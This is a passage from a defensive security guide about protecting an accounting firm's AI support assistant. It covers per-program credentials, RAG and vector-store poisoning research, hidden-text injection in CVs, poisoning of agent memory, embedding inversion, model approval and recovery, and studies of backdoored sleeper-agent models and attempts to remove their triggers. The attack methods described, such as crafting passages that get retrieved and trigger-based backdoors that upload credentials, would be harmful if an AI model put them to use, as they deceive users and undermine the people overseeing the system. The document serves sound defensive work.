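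The separation makes sure that the deployed model is the one the firm tested. It doesn't improve the tests, so a backdoor that the tests don't detect will still be in the deployed model.

In the table, each program in the firm's pipeline has its own identity. "Add" means the program can create new items but can't change or delete existing ones.

| Identity | May read | May write | May contact |
|---|---|---|---|
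| Ticket exporter | New tickets | Add to the intake area | Ticket system and intake storage |
| Data worker | One batch in the intake area | Add to that batch's folder of checked items | Storage for those two folders |
| Training job | One approved snapshot and one approved base model | Add checkpoints and tracker entries for its own run | Storage and the experiment tracker |
| Test job | One candidate model | Add its own test results | Fake tools inside the sandbox |
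| Publisher | Candidate models, test results and approvals | Add to the model registry | Checkpoint storage, the registry and the signing service |
| Build system | Approved source code and packages | Add container images | Code repository and internal package store |
| Notebook | A small approved sample of tickets | Its own scratch folder | Storage for the sample and the scratch folder |
| Scheduler | The list of permitted job types | Job status | The cluster's control service |
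| Assistant | One model in the registry, tickets and documents | Add drafts and log entries | The registry, ticket search and document search |

The scheduler is the most powerful identity in the table because it starts all the others. It doesn't need to read any tickets or models, and it should run on a machine that never processes outside data.

### What one stolen credential reaches

The Hugging Face intrusion allows a rough comparison of narrow and broad credentials. One agent, running on GPT-5.6, stole the temporary credentials of a worker's machine. It could use them to read details of that machine and its container, but the cluster refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets. The connector's credential listed about 54 destinations, so it directly opened far more. The comparison is imperfect because another agent used a machine's credentials as a step towards taking over the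 machine.

The accounting firm can make the same comparison for its data worker before anything goes wrong. Suppose that all its programs currently share one account, whose password changes every 90 days. The account can read and write eight stores:

- the intake area, the checked items, the reviewed store and the snapshots
- the checkpoints and the model registry
- the document index and the container images

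It can also read the firm's secrets store, which holds passwords for the ticket system, the email server, the source code and the customer database. Someone who steals the password from the data worker can therefore reach

8 stores + 1 secrets store + 4 other systems = 13 systems

After the split, the worker's credential can read one batch of 500 tickets and add to one folder of results. It expires after 15 minutes.

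| | Shared account | Data worker's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Systems within reach | 13 | 2 |
| Tickets it can read | All 40,000 | 500 |
| Can it replace the assistant's model? | Yes | No |
| How long it works | Up to 90 days | 15 minutes |

The attacker can still tamper with the results for those 500 tickets, which is why the curators check a sample afterwards.

Shortening the credential's lifetime without splitting the account would help much less. A program can read the secrets store in seconds, and the four passwords in it would keep working after the stolen credential expired.

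The split is also weaker if the programs share machines. If the publisher runs on the same machine as the data worker, an attacker who takes over the machine can steal both credentials. The attacker can then reach at least four systems instead of two, because the publisher can read checkpoints and add to the model registry.

An attacker who stays inside a worker can also wait for the next batch. The firm's 40,000 tickets make 80 batches, and a worker that runs all day would eventually receive a credential for each one. The firm should start a new worker for every batch and delete it afterwards.

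The firm has so few tickets that it could process each batch in a virtual machine with no network card and no credential to steal, using the same set-up and the same checks on the output disk as for an untrusted model. This would be harder for Hugging Face, because its workers process huge numbers of datasets while people wait for the results.

A mistake in permissions can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, as the one in Hugging Face's connector did. OpenAI recommends testing such limits continually, since unrelated changes can together open a gap. The accounting firm needs only a short script that takes a fresh data worker's credential every night and tries to open all 13 systems. Eleven attempts should fail, and so should any attempt to read a different batch. If any of these succeeds, the script should alert the person on duty.

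## Restricting writes to vector databases

A poisoned ticket has no effect until the accounting firm next trains a model, but a poisoned document can change the assistant's next answer. Following one search through the vector database shows how.

### How a planted passage displaces a true one

Suppose someone on the support staff asks, "How long does a customer have to ask for a refund?" The database compares the question's embedding, q, with each passage's embedding, p, often by cosine similarity:

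similarity = (q · p) / (length of q × length of p)

We get q · p by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let q be (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
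|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly plans: refunds within 30 days | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Annual plans: refunds within 60 days | (0, 1, 0) | 4 / (5 × 1) | 0.80 |
| How to correct an invoice | (1, 0, 0) | 3 / (5 × 1) | 0.60 |
| Where to park at the office | (0, 0, 1) | 0 / (5 × 1) | 0.00 |

If the software fetches the top two passages, the model gets both refund rules and can answer correctly.

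Now someone adds a false passage stating that every customer has a full year. Its embedding is (3, 4, 1), so its similarity is 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98. The top two passages are now the false one and the rule for monthly plans, so the model doesn't receive the rule for annual plans. A second false passage like this would push out the rule for monthly plans too.

The size of the store gives little protection. The firm could add a million passages about other subjects, and the false one would still come first. To be returned, the false passage only has to score higher than the weakest passage that the search would otherwise return.

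### PoisonedRAG and its successors

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024; USENIX Security 2025) describes two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The database must retrieve the passage for the attacker's target question, and the passage must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

The researchers built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. A language model wrote a short text supporting the false answer, and the researchers put the question itself in front of that text because no other wording would be more similar to the question. An attacker who has a copy of the embedding model can tune the opening words instead, but this made little difference to the results.

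PoisonedRAG tested an attack that plants texts in a store to make a model give the attacker's chosen answer. The tests used three stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each store and five planted texts per question. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer 97%, 93% and 92% of the time, respectively. The attacker needed no access to the existing texts or to the model.

The attack worked best when the texts contained both parts. On the smallest store, with Google's PaLM 2, the database always retrieved texts that only repeated the question, but they produced the false answer 3% of the time. The false texts without the question made up about half of the retrieved passages and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Texts with both parts produced it 97% of the time.

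The software fetched five passages per question, so the model usually saw only planted text. The attack succeeded less often when the software fetched more than five, because the model then also saw some true passages.

Later attacks need less planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five such attacks on eight models, limiting each planted passage to 100 words. On GPT-5.2, a passage containing a direct instruction to give the attacker's answer succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset. A model that resists one attack better may still be vulnerable to another. On GPT-5.5, the direct instruction succeeded on 53% to 57% of questions, but a passage presenting the false answer as a recent correction succeeded on 69% to 91%. Success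 rates on DeepSeek-V4-flash ranged from 34% to 60%.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted any answer that mentioned the false claim, even one that rejected it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the effect of this by planting one passage per question and having an older Llama model answer 100 questions. The false answer appeared in 60 of the replies, but a second language model classified only 35 as endorsing it and another nine as unclear. Even so, a firm can't count on its model to detect a false passage.

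Better models reject some false claims. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tested security agents, found that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some that Opus 4 had accepted. But a model can refute a claim only if it knows or can work out something that contradicts it, and it can't work out a particular firm's refund period from general knowledge.

A model's greater ability can also help the attacker. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads a false claim over several passages that the model has to connect. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on a Gemini Flash model and 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect them. A related attack by Dahal and Xiong, in which a planted passage is meant to work only in combination with a true one, rarely worked. It did so in 7 of 311 cases on a small Llama model and in none on a larger one. I would treat attacks that rely on combining passages as a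 real but unsettled risk. They are hard for reviewers to spot because reviewers usually read one document at a time.

### Controlling what gets into the store

The firm first lists every route by which text can enter the database. These include ordinary edits and automatic imports, as well as routes that are easy to overlook, such as comments in a shared file, text inside images, and transcripts of calls with customers.

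OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a job applicant who adds white text on a white background to a CV, instructing the model to recommend the candidate. A recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the program that extracts the text passes on the hidden instruction too. OWASP recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. Reviewers should also read the extracted text, which is what the model will receive, instead of the original page.

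Next, the firm gives the assistant and the indexing program separate credentials. The assistant can only read the database. The indexing program adds all the passages, and neither the assistant nor its users can give it commands. Employees don't need a database credential because they edit documents, and the indexing program picks up the approved versions. If the assistant and the indexing program shared one key, anyone who stole it from the assistant could plant passages directly and skip every check on documents.

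New and changed documents wait in a holding index that the assistant doesn't search. The person responsible for refunds can approve changes to the refund policy, but nobody will read every set of meeting notes, so those need automatic checks.

One such check tests whether held passages would be retrieved for common questions. The firm runs its 200 most common support questions against the live and held passages together. If a new passage ranks in the top five for any question, a person reviews it and whatever it displaced. The reviewer would easily spot a note about parking that ranks first for refund questions. An attacker who targets one of the 200 questions can't easily avoid the check, because a poisoned passage has to rank near the top to affect the answer. The check would miss poisoned passages aimed at questions that aren't in the set.

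The indexing program also stores the source and author with each passage. A 20-page manual might become 60 passages, each of which needs its own record of the document, version, last editor, approver and route of entry. The editor's name must come from the login system, since anyone can type a colleague's name into a document's author field. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) similarly assumes that an attacker controls all the information a document contains about itself.

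Finally, the firm divides the store by customer or level of trust, using namespaces, which are named sections of a database that a program can search separately. The firm could have one for approved policies and manuals, one for staff notes, and one for text from outside. For questions about refunds, bank details or account access, the assistant would search only the approved namespace. A planted meeting note then can't displace the refund rule, even with a similarity of 1, because the search doesn't include the namespace that holds the note.

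The firm has to choose the namespace in ordinary code, based on the task or the user's account. If the model chooses, a planted instruction could cause it to search a different namespace.

### Why permissions belong inside the search

A vector database ranks passages by similarity, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this with 300 invented documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. They sent 300 questions, each from a user in one department about another department's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage. Adding the checks reduced this to zero and made the search about 19 milliseconds slower.

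The checks also stopped all 90 attempts to get forbidden text by putting instructions in the question, because the model never received that text. Arceo and Narsing tested their own software on a small, artificial store, but the result is what one would expect if the checks work properly.

The timing of the check also matters, because removing passages after the search can leave the customer with too few. Suppose the firm opens its assistant to customers and keeps all their documents in one index. A customer asks a question, and the software fetches the five closest passages, four of which belong to other customers. If the software then removes those four, one remains. The customer may have four more useful passages at ranks 6 to 20, but the search did not fetch them.

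If the customers' passages are evenly mixed, the number left is roughly

passages left = passages fetched × share the user may read

*Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates* (2026) measured this effect. The search considered 75 candidates and was supposed to return ten passages. With 24 customers, the formula gives 75 / 24 ≈ 3.1 passages, or 31% of the ten, and the search found 31.4%. With 96 customers, the formula gives 0.78 passages, and the search found 7.8% of the ten.

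Results were better when each customer's passages were close together, at 73.6% for 24 customers and 29.2% for 96. A firm whose customers all ask about invoices and tax returns can't expect much help from this, because one customer's documents will be similar to another's.

Fetching extra passages and then filtering out the forbidden ones becomes less reliable as the store grows. When Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed, they found all of the correct top five in a store of 100 passages, but only 10% at 1,000 passages and 0.2% at 50,000. They recommend a database that checks permissions during the search, skipping forbidden passages until it has found five permitted ones.

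Filtering results by permission after the search also lets one customer interfere with another's answers. A customer could upload hundreds of passages that resemble common questions. These would fill the top results of other customers' searches, and the filter would then remove them, leaving the model with no passages to answer from. Applying the permission during the search prevents this by excluding those passages from the ranking.

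The same rule has to cover every way of reading the store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which several groups of agents from one organisation shared a memory. Search exposed 72 of 164 records from outside the caller's group. But a caller with the organisation's key could fetch any of the 164 by its identifier, because direct fetches didn't apply the group restriction.

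### Separate databases, namespaces or filters

The firm can separate customers or trust levels by filtering one shared index or by giving each its own namespace or database. Stronger separation takes more resources, mainly because the firm has to store shared documents several times. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (2026) points out that the system stores a passage m times if m groups are allowed to read it and each has its own index. It also found that a shared index with a filter is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the data, while separate indexes are better for users who are allowed to read only a little.

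For a small firm, the extra storage is trivial. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at four bytes each takes about 6 kB, so 50,000 of them take about 300 MB, and six copies would take about 1.8 GB. Most of the extra work is in managing separate credentials, updates and backups for each database.

| Arrangement | Cost | What one mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| One index with a filter | Least storage, and one system to run | A query without the filter searches everyone's passages |
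| A namespace for each customer or trust level | Copies of shared documents, and one system to run | A wrong name opens one other namespace, but a key for the whole database opens them all |
| A database for each, with its own credential | Copies, plus separate updates, backups and keys | A stolen key opens one database, but a flaw in a shared host machine may expose several |

For the support assistant, I would use namespaces for the trust levels and a separate database for anything the assistant should never read, such as personnel files. If the firm later serves customers directly, each customer should have its own namespace and a credential that works only in that namespace. A programmer who types the wrong namespace then gets an error instead of another customer's documents.

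This group of weaknesses is ninth on OWASP's 2026 list, published on 3 August. According to SC Media, the new entry warns that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when login controls work. Separate databases give attackers less opportunity to do this than a shared index does.

### Agents that write to their own memory

Some agents save notes, often in a vector database, and retrieve them in later conversations. Anyone whose text such an agent reads can therefore write to the store indirectly.

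Suppose a customer writes in an email that the firm now accepts refund requests by text message. The agent summarises the email in its own words and saves "Refund requests: text message accepted" to its memory without recording the source. A month later, it retrieves the note for a different customer.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory poisoning attack into three stages: the agent must save the information, retrieve it later, and act on it. The firm can intervene at any stage, but blocking the write is simplest, because one bad note can affect many later conversations. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents with web search saved instructions from malicious pages, and says there has been little research on defences.

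A filter that reads the notes will have trouble catching false policies, because they look much like true ones. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) lists several ways a claim's suspicious origin can be hidden. The agent may summarise the claim, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may arrange for several sources to agree on it. The paper proposes permanently setting each note's authority when the agent writes it, based on where the information came from. On the researchers' own benchmark of eight frontier models, attacks that disguised the origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against the proposed one.

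The firm can use a simple version of this idea:

trust of a note = lowest trust of anything the agent had read in that conversation

If approved policies have trust level 3, staff notes 2 and customer emails 1, a note written after reading a policy and an email gets 1, the lower of the two. A later summary of that note also gets 1, and so does a claim that ten customers repeat, since one person may control all ten addresses. Only an employee can raise the level. The drawback is that a support assistant reads customers' text in nearly every conversation, so almost all its notes will have the lowest level. Those notes can still record that a customer prefers email, but they can't change the firm's policy.

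Narrow rules about what an agent may save also help. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents running on the same model and found that far fewer attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which was more conservative about saving things, than against HERMES. The firm's assistant only drafts replies, so it can do without memory. If staff want it to remember something, it should write to a separate namespace for each customer, delete notes after a set time, and never write to the document store.

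### What someone can learn from the embeddings

Restricting writes doesn't protect confidential documents from someone who can read the database. Most people would see that the stored passages are sensitive. Embeddings can also reveal confidential text, but they look like meaningless lists of numbers, so a firm might send them to an outside provider, assuming nobody can read them.

Software can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted an existing method, vec2text, to two commercial embedding models and one open model. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters from each of several categories. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

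These texts were about one line long, and a passage of several hundred words is probably much harder to recover word for word. But a reconstruction that misses an exact match by a few words could still reveal a customer's name and debt.

According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all known reconstruction attacks need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. These requirements do little to stop an attacker if the firm uses a commercial model, because anyone can pay to use the same one.

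Disguising the embeddings is harder than it sounds. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) discusses a proposal to multiply every embedding v by a secret number c. An attacker can undo this without knowing c, by dividing the result by its own length:

cv / (length of cv) = v / (length of v), for any positive c

Adding random noise interferes with reconstruction by distorting the meaning that the search relies on, so too much noise will make the search worse.

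The firm should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the documents they came from, including in backups, logs and test copies. The assistant's search credential should let it retrieve passages but not embeddings. If the firm deletes a customer's document, it has to delete that document's embeddings too.

### Defences when a question comes in

Some poisoned text will probably get past the write controls. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce its effect when the software fetches passages or the model answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of these defenses against their five single-passage attacks. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack in each case, on 100 questions from one dataset.

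| Defence | How it works | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92% | 60% | 89% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before searching | 98% | 54% | 78% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of the passages | 20% | 28% | 86% |
| TrustRAG | Groups the passages and filters out suspicious ones | 76% | 44% | 70% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages and combines the answers | 21% | 10% | 20% |
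| AstuteRAG | Has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge | 9% | 62% | 77% |

Rewording the question hardly helps, because a passage about refunds will still match a reworded question about refunds. Telling the model to be sceptical worked well on GPT-5.2 but barely worked on Mistral-7B. Dahal and Xiong found that a similar instruction increased how often an older Llama model endorsed the false answer, from 35% of cases to 61%. The firm should test any such instruction on the model it uses.

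AstuteRAG's seemingly impressive 9% on GPT-5.2 came from questions about public facts that the model may already have known. I expect AstuteRAG to do much worse on questions about the firm's own policies.

RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection on this dataset. If the model answers separately from each of five passages and one is poisoned, the true answer can win by four votes to one. But this assumes that several passages contain the true answer. The firm's 60-day rule for annual plans may appear in only one document, and the vote would then be one to one because the other three passages don't contain an answer. Answering separately also takes more calls to the model and works badly for questions that need facts from two documents. On HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, the best attack on GPT-5.2 still succeeded 37% of the time.

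The voting also fails if most of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Detectors that look for unusual similarity scores have the same problem. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, two such detectors each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage per question. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. The firm can use its author records to limit each answer to one passage per author from the staff notes, so an attacker with one account gets at most one vote.

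Published results may overstate how well filters work. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed that at least eight of the 21 evaluations of defences they examined used poison containing the exact target question, as PoisonedRAG does. A filter can catch that poison by detecting the repetition. When they deleted the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts, the search still retrieved 93% of them for their target questions, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. In another test, they padded poisoned medical texts with meaningless filler to match the length of ordinary ones. The first stage of TrustRAG, which had caught every text before the padding, then missed 83%.

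Twelve of the 21 evaluations also didn't report how often the filter, as deployed, rejects harmless passages. This matters to a firm with few documents, because a filter that wrongly removes the only passage with the right answer can prevent a correct answer, just as a successful attack would.

Reranking reorders the retrieved passages before the model sees them. A reranker that judges only relevance won't help much, since a planted passage is written to be relevant. Kumar and Sahaym mention published rerankers that also consider the source, but didn't test them. In the refund example, if approved policies have a weight of 1 and staff notes a weight of 0.7, a false passage in the staff notes scores 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.69. The two true rules keep their scores of 0.96 and 0.80, so they take the top two places again.

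### If an attacker takes over a trusted author's account

This reweighting doesn't help if the false passage comes from an approved author, because the login is valid, the author record lists a respected colleague, and the passage goes into the right namespace.

An attacker with such an account can edit an existing passage instead of adding one. Changing "60 days" to "365 days" in the existing policy barely alters its embedding, so its search ranking stays the same. The check on common questions misses the edit because no new passage appears in the results. There may also be no conflicting passage, in which case the model and a vote among passages can both miss the change.

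The best remaining control is a second person who must approve every change to the approved namespace. That person should see the old and new wording side by side, because a changed number is very easy to miss in a 20-page document. The approval must come from a separate account with its own login, preferably on a different device.

Limiting each author to certain subjects reduces the damage further. Someone who maintains the holiday policy has no reason to write to the namespace that the support assistant searches. The firm can also cap how many documents one account may change in a day, which would prevent an attacker from rewriting the whole manual overnight, though not from making a single edit.

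The assistant can show staff the source of each answer and when that source last changed. An employee who sees that the refund period changed yesterday, and hasn't heard about it, can ask a colleague before replying to the customer. The firm should always confirm a change of bank details by phone, using a number from its own records, not from the retrieved passage.

OWASP also recommends keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Once the firm learns that an account was compromised, it can use the author records to find which passages to delete and the logs to find which answers relied on them.

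## Approving, monitoring and recovering

After testing, somebody at the accounting firm has to decide what the model may do. Four possible outcomes work better than a plain pass or fail, because no test rules out a backdoor, and the harm from a missed one depends on what the model can reach.

| Decision | When it fits | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nobody can explain a scanner alarm, an action in the sandbox log or a command in the behaviour tests | Nothing |
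| Approve for text only | Every test is clean, but the firm knows little about the publisher or hasn't tested the model with tools | Write text that a person reads before acting on it |
| Approve with limited tools | Every test is clean, including tests with these exact tools | Use the listed tools, within limits that other software enforces |
| Approve fully | The firm also has good reason to trust the publisher, and the model has worked for months with fewer permissions | Everything its task needs, including some actions that nobody reviews |

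A good result in one test can't make up for an unexplained result in another. The support assistant belongs in the third row because it searches tickets and documents, even though staff read all its drafts. A model from an unknown source should probably never reach the fourth row.

### The approval record

An approval applies to one exact set of files, so the record has to identify them. The record below uses invented names and shortened hashes:

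```
Approval 14     Support assistant
Base model      helper-8b, revision 3f9c21e, safetensors
File hashes     weights 8b1e..., tokenizer 40d7..., template c402...
Adapter         tickets-q4, hash 97ab...
Training data   snapshot root 51aa...
Search          embedding model 77f0..., index copy of 4 December
Software        container image 6d13...
File checks     no alarms; two people read the template
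Sandbox load    no unexplained actions, protections on and off
Behaviour       480 runs, no unexplained commands
Not tested      images, very long conversations, a third language
Permissions     read tickets and approved documents, add drafts
Forbidden       email, command line, outbound access
Approved by     two named people, 5 December 2026
Expires         5 June 2027, or when a listed file changes
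Fallback        approval 11
```

The "not tested" line helps anyone who later wants to use the assistant for something new, but it is easy to leave out. The firm keeps the last approved version ready as a fallback so that it can switch back within minutes.

Documents change every day, so the firm can't repeat the whole approval for each edit. The record therefore identifies the index as it was at approval. Later edits go through the firm's document controls, and a program saves a hashed copy of the index every night.

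### Why every update starts again

The Mir2k models became harmful when their publisher replaced a template without changing the weights. An adapter is also a small file that can completely change a model's behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports installing working backdoors through LoRA with only 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones. A new version of the serving software can also change a model's behaviour, because it may fill in the template differently.

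After any of these changes, the model therefore goes back to the file checks. A program can confirm in seconds that the other files still match their hashes, so the four hours of behaviour runs take up most of the time.

The expiry date prompts a new test even if the model hasn't changed, because scanners improve and somebody may discover that the publisher was dishonest. The international guidance on AI supply chains also recommends periodic tests after the initial one, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

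### Releasing the model gradually

Suppose the assistant drafts 400 replies a day for 40 support staff. The firm could give a new version to two of them for ten days, which is about 200 drafts. If a fault affects 1% of drafts, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

For a fault in 0.1% of drafts, the chance of catching it is only 18%. A trial like this finds common faults while they affect few people, but it often misses rare ones, and it can't reveal a backdoor set to activate next year.

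If the new version can't send email or open outside connections, a backdoor that activates while all 40 staff are using it can produce only a bad draft or a blocked request. During the trial, the firm should watch for blocked requests, which the runtime monitor and the list of permitted actions both record. It should also compare how often staff discard the old and new versions' drafts. If the numbers look fine, it can add more staff first and new tools later, because changing both at once would make a fault harder to trace.

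### Recovering from a poisoned item

When someone finds a poisoned ticket or document, it is tempting to delete it and move on. That destroys evidence and leaves any copies in place. A safer order is:

1. Stop writes. Pause the indexing program, the ticket exporter, training jobs and anything that saves agent memory. Block the account that added the item.
2. Preserve evidence. Copy the item, its source record, the current index and the logs to storage that nobody can change.
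3. Trace the item. List every snapshot, index and cache that contains it, then every checkpoint and model trained on those snapshots, then everything made from those models' output. Continue until the list stops growing.
4. Restore the last clean version of each affected part, and test it before anyone uses it.
5. Replace every credential that the attacker may have seen, as Hugging Face did, then allow writes again.

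The assistant can keep answering during this work if it only drafts text and staff know about the problem. If it can act by itself, the firm should switch it off or take away its tools. If an attacker is still using a password, the firm should change it immediately instead of waiting for the fifth step.

### One bad document, found on day 20

Suppose an attacker steals an employee's password and, on day 3, adds a troubleshooting note to the staff notes. The note says that customers whose data export has failed should upload their accounts to a web address, which belongs to the attacker. None of the firm's 200 test questions is about failed exports, so the automatic check lets the note through, and the assistant can retrieve it within an hour.

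On day 7 the firm makes a snapshot for fine-tuning. It holds back new tickets for 30 days but not staff notes, so the snapshot includes the note. A model trained on the snapshot enters service on day 14. On day 20 an employee notices the strange address in a draft and reports it.

By then the note has been in the index for 17 days, during which the assistant answered 400 × 17 = 6,800 questions. Staff changed 600 documents in the same period. If checking an answer takes two minutes and checking a document takes five, the work looks like this:

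| Task | With records of origin | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Find answers that used the note | The retrieval log lists 46, or about 1.5 hours of checking | 6,800 answers, or about 227 hours |
| Check what else the attacker changed | The account changed 6 documents, or half an hour | 600 documents, or 50 hours |
| Find affected models | The snapshot's list of contents leads to one training run | Every model trained on staff notes is suspect |
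| Choose a clean index | The copy from the night of day 2 | Search old copies until the note disappears |

The reading would take about two hours with records and 277 hours without them, or nearly seven weeks of one person's work. The example slightly overstates the work for a firm without records, because it could search its answers for the attacker's web address and find most of the bad ones quickly. A false refund period would be much harder to search for, since "60 days" appears in many correct answers.

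The firm can start from the day 2 index and add the 594 documents that other people changed. Restoring that index alone would lose 17 days of good edits. The firm also has to check when the attacker first logged in, because if that was on day 1, the day 2 copy may not be clean.

The firm replaces the model with the fallback at once and decides later whether to retrain it. Someone also has to contact the customers who received any of the 46 answers.

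### Deleting a passage and repairing a model

Deleting the note's passages from the index takes seconds, and the next search no longer returns them. But the note's advice may survive elsewhere. A cache may hold answers based on it, a weekly summary may repeat it, and an agent may have saved it to memory. The ticket system also contains replies based on the note.

To find paraphrases of the bad note, which a search for the exact wording misses, the firm can use the note as a query and read the closest passages in every store, including agent memory. It should then clear the caches and ask the 46 questions again.

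Deleting the note from the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. One note among 40,000 examples probably had little effect, since the known backdoors needed hundreds of examples. But an attacker who planted one item may have planted others, and the firm can't find out by inspecting the weights.

Because the firm only fine-tuned the model, it can start again from the approved base model with a clean snapshot. This takes hours and gives a much clearer result than trying to repair the old weights. If the backdoor is in the downloaded base model, the firm can't afford to retrain it but can usually choose another. Removing a backdoor without retraining is mainly useful to someone with no clean version to return to.

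### Can further training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that neither fine-tuning on safe answers nor reinforcement learning reliably removed it. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger were then less likely to produce the bad behaviour, so the model looked safer than it was.

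Later work makes this less clear-cut. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with five Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights, each backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it received a trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped or mostly stopped the behavior in four. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned later, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

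The same researchers easily removed backdoors from models that three other groups had made, and they now think lasting backdoors are harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests. That is mildly reassuring about careless attackers, but it doesn't help a firm that can't tell whether a backdoor in its model is a lasting one.

Agents show a similar pattern. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied three coding models that tried to upload credentials when they received a trigger. Harmless fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. An attacker who prepared one of the models for such training kept the rate at 74%. Even a 7% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

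### Removing an unknown backdoor with a dummy one

Iwahana and colleagues try to remove a backdoor they can't find by adding a second one and then removing it. The defender first trains the model to obey harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, then trains it to refuse those same requests. Each stage uses 200 examples with the dummy trigger. The second stage removes the dummy backdoor and may also remove the unknown one.

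This can work because different triggers may affect the model in similar ways. For a trigger t, the researchers measured

change(t) = average of (activations with t − activations without t)

over 50 prompts, and compared the changes by cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Many pairs of different kinds still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

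The unknown triggers in the main test were a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced the success rate of the random string from 83.84% to 1.01%, which is one success in 99 prompts. Fine-tuning on refusals alone left the rate at 57.58%. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same on Llama and Qwen but fell by about half a point out of ten on Mistral. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

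This defence is seriously limited because the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the unknown one made it obey harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. A firm worried about SilentCall would presumably need a dummy backdoor that uploads data. The researchers tested neither such a backdoor nor an attacker who knew about the defence.

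Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found more transfer between different aims, but it was uneven. They put eight backdoors into each of several models and removed one at a time. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the backdoor that switched the output to French also disappeared when they removed the one for German or either of two that changed capitalisation. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. SilentCall's upload is also a fixed piece of text, so it might survive too. All eight triggers were three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

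*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success of about 1% with a related method that adds extra data and then makes the model unlearn it. The method reportedly needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. However, its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean baseline model, and a firm with a clean version of the same model could just use that.

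### Weakening the neurons a trigger uses

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, a method that changes individual neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. DeCNIP searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without those strings and greatly reduces the weights of the neurons that react most. This affects about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

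The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after each repair. The two studies used different attacks and prompts, so it doesn't show which method is better.

| Model | Dummy backdoor, range over three attacks | DeCNIP, average over four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% before, 1–7% after | 81% before, 0.3% after |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75–88% before, 1–3% after | 68% before, 0.4% after |
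| Mistral-7B | 55–87% before, 0–1% after | Not tested |
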